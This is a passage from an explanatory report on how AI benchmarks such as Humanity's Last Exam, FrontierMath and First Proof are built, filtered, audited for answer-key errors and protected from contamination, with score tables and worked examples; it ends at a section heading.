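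Adversarial filtering means keeping only the draft items that current AI models answer wrongly. It takes little work and guarantees that the test starts out hard for those models, so their first scores are very weak evidence of their ability. For example, o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were selected partly because o1 had failed them.

The organisers say that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The scores are above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The allowance for one correct answer on multiple-choice questions may also have helped o1, the strongest of the main filtering models.

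A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model always solves 200 of 1,000 draft items, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the remaining 600, so it scores 30%. If a tester runs the model once and discards everything it solves, about 700 items remain, made up of the 600 it never solves and about 100 that it happened to miss. If the tester runs the same model again on those items, it scores about 7%.

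Now suppose its successor solves all 200 of the uncertain items every time but otherwise performs the same. Its score rises from 30% to 40% on the original 1,000 items, but doubles from 7% to 14% on the filtered test. A headline about a doubled score would be accurate but would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

A model with different strengths can gain even more. If a rival matches the first model's 30% on the original items, but its successes are unrelated to the first model's, filtering against the first model leaves the rival's score at 30%. Anyone who saw only the filtered test would think the rival was four times as good.

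Real models tend to fail the same questions, which limits this effect. DeepSeek R1 was not used in the filtering and scored 8.5% on the exam's text questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8% on the full set. Being left out of the filtering therefore did little by itself to raise a model's score. When GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, most of the gain probably came from greater ability, or from exposure to questions that were public by then.

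Filtering also affects what authors choose to ask. An author can stump a model with a problem that takes several steps of new reasoning, or with a fact that hardly anyone has written down. Finding such a fact is usually much less work. The exam's guidelines explicitly allowed precise historical details, trivia and local customs. A system that has never come across the relevant anatomy cannot work out the number of tendons in the hummingbird question by reasoning; it would need to find the right paper or examine a hummingbird. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so it is far from a trivia quiz, but filtering does not favour reasoning over recall.

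The filter is also bad at catching mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review. Reviewers have to find these errors, and later checks of both benchmarks found that many remained.

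Testers can keep the benefits of filtering and avoid some of the distortion by filtering with one group of models and basing their headline comparisons on another. They can also keep a random sample of the drafts that the filtering models solved and report scores on it separately. Those scores would show whether a new system has improved in general or only on the kind of question that survives filtering. Running each filtering model several times would remove more of the questions it can sometimes solve, but would also push its score even closer to zero. The exam's organisers chose not to filter more strictly and left those questions in.

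### How long each test lasted

The score on Humanity's Last Exam has risen from 8.0% to 61.4% in under two years, but the conditions changed along the way.

| System | Score | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o1, early 2025 | 8.0% | One of the filtering models |
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | 26.6% | A research agent, on an earlier set of over 3,000 questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | Released after the questions became public |
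| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Released after the questions became public |
| Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 61.4% | Released after the questions became public; a different organisation ran the test |

Fortune (2025) called the deep research result a nearly threefold jump over o1 and R1. Deep research is an agent that can spend up to 30 minutes gathering information, whereas the organisers had o1 answer directly, so some of the jump came from the tools and extra time. The organisers later checked for searchable questions using fairly weak search models, so a better agent may still find answers those models missed.

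The latest score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which puts Claude Fable 5.1 second at 59.1%. The gap between 61.4% and 59.1% is less than two standard errors by the formula used earlier for item counts. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often confuse scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only questions. About 14% of the questions include an image, so if the 61.4% covers only the text questions, the score on the full exam could be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Either way, the rise since o1 is far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

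Scores on the exam can still rise, but probably by less than the missing 39 points. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, so a perfect system might score only about 85%.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath ran out much sooner. The table covers only the private problems. The original set had 48 of them, and the set had 41 after Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

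| System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, July 2025 | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | 40 of 41 |

The first score has the same weakness as o1's 8.0%, because the question writers earned their reward by defeating o4-mini. Here too, other models did no better. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models read and write ten times as much text on each problem, then retested only a selection of recent, strong ones.

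Each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between systems' scores are unreliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems and together solved eight different ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's three-problem lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is well within that kind of variation.

The correction in June 2026 makes the last two scores hard to compare with the earlier ones. Epoch AI repaired 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, says that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The correction could have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score to at most 30 of 41, or 73%. That assumes that none of the 18 problems it had solved was removed, and that it would have solved all 12 repaired problems after failing them all before. Apart from luck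 between runs, the rest of the climb to 98% must come from better systems or better conditions.

On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the only FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

Systems therefore reached top scores on the more expensive test first. One likely reason is that developers can train models on large quantities of mathematics with checkable answers, while nobody can train a model to deduce an obscure fact. Another is that Epoch AI had corrected the test's answer key by then, and no system can score 98% on a test whose key has many wrong answers. The other exam has lasted longer, but this is weak evidence that its questions are better, because systems can keep failing a question indefinitely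 if its answer key is wrong.

The gap in difficulty between tiers also seems to be smaller for machines than for people. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4. A typical undergraduate could solve some of the easiest problems but none in Tier 4. Errors in the original problems make the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that testers should measure difficulty on machines as well as ask experts to judge it.

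### When few people can write the next question

Scientific American reports that only a small group of people in the world could write Tier 4 problems, and even they struggled. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who helped lead the Berkeley meeting, gave o4-mini a number theory question he considered worthy of a PhD student. The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version of the question and produced a correct solution within about ten minutes. Ono also consults for Epoch AI, so he is not a neutral source, but an author has little reason to exaggerate how easily a machine solved his own problem.

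Reviewers are in short supply too. Giving 13,000 questions one to three reviews each takes 13,000 to 39,000 reviews. Humanity's Last Exam asked reviewers mainly to judge whether a question met the guidelines and did not expect them to verify every solution in full. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can hardly check from published work. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the answer and that the others had missed.

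If only one specialist can write or review an item, nobody else can check its answer key or attempt it to provide a human comparison. If she later takes a job with an AI company, the testers may have to drop the item. A small pool of authors also gives each of them more influence over the project, so a test that relies on a few dozen people needs to keep their trust. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that many contributors did not know the details of its arrangement with OpenAI.

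It helps when colleagues can follow a solution they could not have found themselves. Epoch AI makes good use of this by having authors work with their nearest colleagues. A tester could go further by asking for a step-by-step solution and paying two specialists from neighbouring fields to check each step. More people can check a problem this way than can invent it, though their number also shrinks as the problems get harder.

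Testers can also draw questions from work that experts have already done. *First Proof* describes RealMath, a benchmark that automatically collects questions with short answers from new mathematics papers. This method needs far fewer question writers, and the original researchers have already worked out the answers. However, it favours fields such as probability and statistics, whose theorems more often produce a definite number or formula. The questions are also public, so testers need to replace them regularly.

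Language models could draft far more items than human authors can, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. An item reveals little about the model that wrote it, or any stronger one, if that model can solve it, but a model that can't solve its own item can't say which answer is right. A model can avoid this problem in the same ways a human author can, by working backwards from a known solution or by spending more time on the item than the test allows. In other cases a human expert has to work out or confirm the answer, so AI drafting leaves a shortage of people to check items rather than to write them.

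That can still be worthwhile, because checking a solution often takes less time than inventing a problem. AI can also help with the checking, but only as long as people can tell which of the errors it flags are real. In 2026, Epoch AI used AI to flag possible errors in FrontierMath and had people review the problems before it released the corrected set.

Testers who use AI-drafted items also need to check whether the drafting model has an advantage. A model may score higher on items that it or a closely related model wrote, because they reflect its knowledge and phrasing. Testers can measure this by having models from several companies draft equal numbers of items, then comparing each model's score on its own company's items with its score on the others.

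## Checking the answer key

No matter who writes a question, the answer in the key may be wrong, and a system that answers correctly then gets no credit. This barely lowers a weak system's score, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway. Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A system that can solve 10% of the questions scores about 9.5%. A system that can solve all of them scores 95%, and all of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

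Errors in a test's answer key limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system can score above 95% only by giving some of those same wrong answers, either because it shares the test writers' misconceptions or because it has seen the key.

### How filtering collects wrong keys

Adversarial filtering makes this problem much worse. Suppose 5% of draft items have wrong keys, and the filtering model's answer differs from the wrong key 99% of the time. The testers keep only the items that the model appears to miss. If the model solves a share s of the sound drafts, the share of kept items with wrong keys is

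0.05 × 0.99 / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × (1 − s))

For 1,000 drafts, this gives the following results.

| Sound drafts the model solves | Sound items kept | Wrong-key items kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | about 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | about 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | about 50 | 84% |

A stronger filtering model removes more of the sound items but almost none of the items with wrong keys. Human reviewers then have to find those errors very reliably. Even if they catch four out of five wrong keys and never reject a sound item, the share in the bottom row falls only to about 51%.

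The calculation assumes that authors make mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard questions. They probably make more on hard ones, which would raise all three percentages. But models repeat some popular misconceptions, and the filter discards a wrong key if the model makes the same mistake as the author.

### Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents, Crow, and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while about 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*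 adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

Ríos links the errors to the exam's filter, which is plausible even if the question writers were not unusually careless. If chemistry and biology questions passed the filter at the same rate as the rest, and reviewers removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, wrong keys in just over 5% of the attempts would be enough to produce 29% in the finished exam.

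An answer that contradicts a published paper isn't always wrong, and FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent was useful. The exam's organisers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% when they counted every question on which even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between the audits may therefore come from different definitions of an error.

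A team at Alibaba has since checked the whole exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, outside specialists separately judged each question, its final answer and the author's worked solution, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 of the 2,500 items without changes.

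In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to items that looked fixable, and AI models generated additional proposals. In-house experts then chose or combined the proposals. They were told to change as little as possible and to preserve what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed in the collection, labeled with the reason they were uncertain and the kind of specialist who could resolve them. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so faulty questions in the humanities mostly ended up in the uncertain group.

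The researchers then compared models' scores on the original and corrected text-only questions. They report that models scored higher on the corrected versions, by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole set and 30 to 40 points on items that had a faulty question or answer.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Repaired items, original | Repaired items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
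| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical scores in both of the original columns, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, and the gains quoted in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. Despite these uncertainties, the correction clearly raised every score by a similar amount and left the overall order unchanged, although GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the repaired items.

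Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 73% of items outside the 668 accepted did not all have wrong keys. The table allows a rough estimate of how many revisions did affect scores. For five of the seven models, the gain on all items is about 26% of the gain on repaired items, so about 26% of the text questions must have had a changed question or answer. That is well above the organisers' estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of public answers. Where the final answer was at fault, it was usually plainly incorrect, with the share ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

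The same arithmetic shows that both models did better on the repaired items than on the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 must have solved about 40% of the unchanged items, compared with 52% of the repaired ones, and Grok 4.1 about 24% and 43%. The selection effect would explain this, because even an easy question passes the filter if its key is wrong. Some of the uncertain items, which count as unchanged here, probably still have wrong keys, and this would lower the scores on that group. A more worrying possibility is that the repairs moved the key towards the answers that AI models tend to give. We can't separate these explanations using the scores alone, but specialists could test the last one by solving a sample of the repaired items without seeing any proposed answer.

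### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath was checked much more carefully before its release. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Reviewers then rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20, and Epoch AI offered rewards to people who reported more.

According to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, the sample had only 35 problems, of which two had wrong answers and six lacked a necessary assumption. Two out of 35 is consistent with a true rate of wrong answers anywhere between about 1% and 19%. If the six incomplete problems were separate from the two with wrong answers, the reviewers found faults in 23% of the sample.

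On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath. It believed most of the flags were valid but held back the corrected scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. A month later it released version 2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Another 19 in Tier 4 bring the total to 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The share was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, so the hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty.

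abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, says that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors, and that they included lost minus signs, counts that were off by one, and correct mathematics that someone had copied wrongly into the checking code. This is a humorous commentary that gives no source for the claim about GPT-5.5, but the description fits the phrase "small but critical errors" in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A small slip is enough, because there is no partial credit.

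The correction raised scores without much changing the ranking. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 led Tiers 1 to 3 with 87%. The original scores would have seriously misled anyone using them to judge how much of this mathematics AI could do. If no system could earn a mark on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original Tiers 1 to 3 was about 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% may have been close to the maximum. That limit is rough, because a correct answer may still have been marked right on some faulty problems.

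A faulty answer key can therefore barely affect how systems rank against each other and still invalidate a claim about how capable they are. Claims of superintelligence are exposed to this problem because they compare a system with human experts, not just with other systems.

Programming benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys, which are sets of test programs. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified exposed one example, and Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes repeated trouble with incorrect or insufficient test cases in LiveCodeBench. Incorrect tests can lower scores by rejecting good programs, while insufficient tests can raise them by accepting bad ones.

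### A procedure for checking and correcting a key

The audits suggest a procedure that testers can follow before and after they release a test.

1. **Have someone solve the item again.** Give a specialist the question without the key or the author's solution, and enough time to work on it properly.
2. **Have two people review it separately.** Neither reviewer should know who wrote the item, what the other reviewer thinks or which models failed it. They should look for missing assumptions as well as wrong answers.
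3. **Look for strong models that agree against the key.** If models from several developers give the same answer and the key has a different one, send the item back to human experts.
4. **Decide what to do with the item.** Keep it, correct it, remove it or label it as disputed, and record the reason.
5. **Publish every correction.** Give the test a new version number, list what changed and update the affected scores.

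Solving the item again is far more informative than reading the author's solution, because a reader can easily make the same mistake as the author. In the middle row of the filtering table, 34% of the kept items have wrong keys. Suppose a specialist correctly solves 80% of the items with correct keys and repeats the author's mistake on 2% of the others. If her answer matches the key, the chance that the key is wrong falls from 34% to about 1%. If it doesn't match, the chance rises to about 72%.

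This works less well as the questions get harder. If the specialist can solve only 30% of the sound items, a match still leaves only about a 3% chance of a wrong key. But a mismatch raises the chance of a wrong key only to about 42%, because she fails so many sound items. The testers will also have many more mismatches to investigate. When a single problem takes days, many projects will be able to fully re-solve only a random sample. That sample should be much larger than 35 if they intend to publish an error rate.

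An easy way to find possible errors in the remaining answers is to look for questions where models agree with each other but not with the key. Two systems are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong twelve-digit number. They are much more likely to choose the same wrong option out of five, so agreement is weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions. It is also weaker when the models learned from much the same text. Zhai and colleagues asked experts to look again when models disagreed extremely with the key, but did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

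Models' stated confidence may help testers find badly worded questions. In the same study, average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points when the researchers repaired a faulty question. A tester could first check the questions on which a model is less confident than usual, although low confidence may just mean that a question is hard.

An item may also be faulty if weak models pass it more often than strong ones. Finding such items takes many results per item, which few benchmarks have. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of how 19 AI models did on 1,792 items from Humanity's Last Exam, but only 39% of its cells contain a result. That is about seven results per item, enough to suggest which items to check but too few to establish that any of them is faulty.

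All of these alarms are biased toward finding answer-key errors that lower strong models' scores. Testers who investigate only the items those models fail will miss the errors that raise their scores, so they should also check a random sample of the items the models passed.

Testers need to record in the correction log how they updated old scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI could re-mark the models' stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other problem contained an error, so the models had to attempt it again. Epoch AI reran it only with models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-5.2 Pro as one of the two configurations that deserved credit for both problems, which was worth about four percentage points.

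Rerunning only the better models saved money and probably made little difference to the ranking. But the weaker models had no chance to gain the same point, and a log should record details like this. The testers should also keep the old version of the key so that others can calculate how much of a rise in scores comes from corrections. If the items are private, the log can give an item's number and the type of error without revealing the question.

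### When the system under test helps to correct the key

AI models are already useful for finding errors, and a test of very capable systems will probably depend on these models. But if testers let them decide which answers are right, the score will measure agreement with the models rather than correctness.

Suppose a test has 100 items and a perfect answer key, and several leading models give the same wrong answer on ten items. The testers take this agreement as proof that the key is wrong and change those ten answers. The models' scores rise from 90% to 100%. A better system that solves all 100 items now scores 90% and ranks below the weaker models. A test of superintelligence must avoid this error above all, because it would hide the ability the test is meant to detect.

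One repair that Zhai and colleagues print shows how hard the judgement can be. The question is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what acceptance rate to expect in a check where the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two jobs use different routines on the graphics chip and so produce slightly different numbers. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware might well prefer the original answer. If the question was about practice, the repair replaced specialist knowledge with the textbook answer that a model is most likely to give.

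The auditor's interests matter too. Alibaba tested its own Qwen models on the exam it had corrected. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and owns most of the original problems, so it would matter if one of its models had helped choose which answer keys to change. The results are somewhat reassuring in both cases, because another company's model came first on the corrected version. But this is weak evidence, since a biased correction could raise a company's score without putting its model first.

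The most important safeguard is to require evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model. A model may point out a possible error and offer an argument, but the key should change only if people can check the argument step by step, or if specialists who haven't seen the model's answer reach the same result. Sometimes the check is quick. In one of the mathematics items that Zhai and colleagues corrected, the answer was a formula in n, and checking small values of n was enough to show, without trusting a model, that the key's formula was wrong.

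Testers can also measure how often their reviewers accept false objections. They can take 50 items whose keys they are sure of, attach a persuasive but false objection to each, and mix them in with the real flags. If the reviewers overturn four of the 50 keys, they are accepting about 8% of the false objections. Testers can plant known errors in the same way to measure how many real mistakes the reviewers miss.

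It also helps to audit the key with models that are not taking the test. If too few developers have models strong enough for this, the testers can record which model proposed each correction. They can then give each company's system a second score that leaves out corrections proposed only by that company's models. Separate scores for unchanged and corrected items would let readers see whether a system's lead depends on the corrections.

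None of this settles an item when the experts can't tell whether the model or the author is right. The honest course is to call the item disputed and report two scores, one counting every disputed item as a failure and the other counting every one as a pass, to show how much these items could affect the result. On the full corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, which has 689 uncertain items, the two scores would be almost 28 points apart, compared with 19 points between the best and worst models in the table above. A formal proof could settle the dispute for some mathematics items, although Epoch AI warns that the formal statement of a problem may contain errors.

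## Clean-room writing of new items

A correct answer key is of little use if the system under test has already seen the questions. Contamination is a system's exposure to test items or their answers before or during the test. It often happens after a benchmark is published and copies of its questions spread across the web, but an author can also compromise an item while writing it. Clean-room writing tries to prevent contamination at the writing stage by isolating authors from published material, AI services and anyone with a stake in the score.

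The term "clean-room" comes from the software industry. In the early 1980s several companies wanted to sell computers that could run programs written for the IBM PC, but IBM owned the copyright in the PC's built-in start-up code. Phoenix Technologies had one group of engineers study IBM's code and describe what it did. Another group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from that description. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the job it does, so Phoenix could sell the new program as long as nobody had copied IBM's code. To prove that nobody had, Phoenix needed good records of who had seen what.

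No agreed standard sets out what a clean room for benchmarks requires, so each project makes its own rules. Applied to test writing, the idea asks authors to:

- Write each item from scratch. Changing the names and numbers in a published problem is not enough, because a system that has learned the original can reuse its solution.
- Keep drafts out of AI services, including grammar checkers, translators and the assistants built into text editors.
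- Record where the item came from, who has seen it, and which publications come closest to it.
- Stay independent of the developers whose systems will take the test.

The comparison with software is imperfect. Phoenix could find programmers who had never seen IBM's code, but nobody can write a research question in algebraic topology without having read a lot of algebraic topology. Test authors also have to prevent their questions from leaking, while Phoenix's main task was to avoid copying IBM's code.

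### How much familiar questions can raise a score

Writing new items is expensive, so it helps to know how much contamination distorts scores. One of the best-known measurements concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models. They matched this new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. They also asked other people to pick the odd one out from groups of four old problems and one new one. These people picked the new problem about 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

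A model that has learned arithmetic in general should do about equally well on GSM8K and the new set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

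That doesn't prove the strongest models had never seen GSM8K. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gains almost nothing from memorising the answers, so this method stops detecting contamination once a test becomes too easy. The method also needs many items. For a model that scores about 80% on both GSM1k and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is easy to detect. With two sets of ten problems, the standard error would be about 18 points.

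*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found a cheaper source of parallel items in school mathematics contests, which set new problems every year. It compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME problems, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the new 2025 problems, using human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the older problems than the human results predicted, a strong sign of contamination. However, a new contest problem can still closely resemble one already on the web.

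### How authors compromise an item before release

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The comments in *First Proof* on the project's first ten questions show how hard it is to keep even these problems clean.

An author can easily overlook her own earlier work, including recorded talks, which can reveal as much as written work. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof for his question on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the note and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024, so a system that found and understood their paper would have an advantage.

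The answer may also already exist under another name. Tamara Kolda asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the best AI solution was better than her own. She then searched for the technique it used and found the main idea in an existing paper. An author can search the literature carefully beforehand and still miss such a paper, because she doesn't yet know what to search for.

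The organisers tried all ten questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two of the proofs held up under expert review. According to the authors' comments, those two answered Kileel's and Kolda's questions. With only ten questions this could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if closely related published work made a question easier for the models.

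Drafts can leak in more ordinary ways. Authors email them to each other, keep them in shared folders and edit them online. Someone may forward a link, or accidentally leave a folder public long enough for a web crawler to copy it. Even if nothing leaks, another mathematician may publish the same result before the item is used.

### Trial runs and adversarial filtering

Trial runs on hosted models, which run on a company's own computers, let authors filter out items that current models can solve, but authors have to send every draft to the companies whose systems they plan to test. If a model solves a draft, the company may also have a record of the solution. An author who skips the trial run keeps her item private but may not find out that it is too easy or that someone has already published the answer.

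For the first batch, the organisers tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of sharing their data for training, but Google still kept it for three days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat for longer once it had removed the link to the author, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers had read it.

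The First Proof organisers were more careful with the second batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes trial runs in which the authors sent their problems to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and allowed them up to 30 minutes. The runs used "zero data retention", meaning that the company agrees not to store the request. The organisers dropped two problems as a result. A model had immediately reduced one to a known result, and a search with a language model had found a paper from which the other followed quickly.

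The added privacy weakened the filter. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available with zero data retention, so the problem writers could not try their problems on it. The models they did use solved none of the ten final problems, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro later solved about half of them in the test. Gilbert, a contributor, adds in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the zero-retention versions did not search the web and sometimes invented references. That makes them poor at finding a published answer that the problem's writer has missed.

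Authors could avoid the conflict by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. For now, such a model would be a very weak filter. The open-weight system in First Proof's third batch solved none of the ten problems, so it would have let all of them through, including the nine that the best system solved.

A short wait between the trial and the test offers some protection against leaked problems. The second-batch trials ended on 30 April 2026, and First Proof tested only models that were publicly available by 28 May, so a developer would have had about four weeks to notice a leaked problem, train on it and release the new model. A benchmark meant to last for years does not have this protection.

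A filter's results can go out of date within a month or two. In the trial of Gilbert's own problem, the models struggled with one combinatorial step. Before the formal test, OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics that she expected models to manage this step too. Her problem ended up in a separate set that First Proof released for public experiments.

### How First Proof changed over three batches

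| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of test | February 2026 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length of human proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone who wanted to | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems | No limit | Four | Five |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | 30 referees, four possible verdicts | 30 referees, scores from −1 to 1 |
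| Best result | 2 of 10, in the organisers' own trials | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Each batch has ten problems. Most of those in the first batch were lemmas, smaller results that the authors needed for a larger paper. The organisers published the problems with encrypted answers and gave the public about a week to solve them. The Sociable reports that OpenAI first claimed at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and later claimed six. Its unreleased models had worked alongside human mathematicians, and its chief scientist admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". Nobody could verify how much of the work the models had done on their own.

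For the second batch, First Proof therefore ran all the tests itself and put in writing what it expected of its authors. They were not to discuss their problems with any AI system outside the zero-retention trials, or to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Each author also submitted a statement in advance on what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. Another specialist checked each human proof before the test. Gilbert recalls about 20 draft problems, and an "us vs them" mood among their writers towards the AI companies.

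The referees graded 39 anonymous AI solutions as if reviewing them for a mathematics journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with solving "six or seven" problems, and First Proof's later figures imply seven. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

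First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a similar process for the October test, in which unpublished problems were refereed before the final selection. The paper does not say whether authors tried their drafts on hosted models again. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input. Thirty reviewers then spent two days grading the solutions without knowing which system had produced them.

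ProofCouncil, a harness an academic team built around several companies' models, had the best result, solving nine problems for $1,888. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system, and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions therefore cost more than $900 each. The open-weight system cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission.

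*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the other two scores. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, so adding a harness can make a model's results worse.

The third batch also introduced negative marks to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. Referees could score a solution as low as −1, while a missing solution scored zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system would gain on average from submitting only when its chance of being right was above one half. Siege, which declined five problems, is the clearest example of what the rule can do. Under this simplified scheme, a system with three correct proofs and two wrong ones would finish with 1 point, while one with four correct and six wrong would finish with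 −2.

The headline results don't show this difference because they count only the solutions that scored at least 0.5 for correctness, so a wrong proof lowers a system's result no more than a missing one. The average scores are also needed to judge whether a system can detect its own failures.

First Proof keeps its authors separate from AI companies, but those companies provide some of its funding. The first batch had no funding. The project accepted unrestricted donations for the later batches from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had systems in the third batch. In the second batch, it used such donations to create problems and assess solutions, including modest research funding for referees, but not to pay its editorial board. Anonymous grading makes it harder for referees to favour a donor, but the project still has an interest in keeping its donors.

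### The price of clean problems

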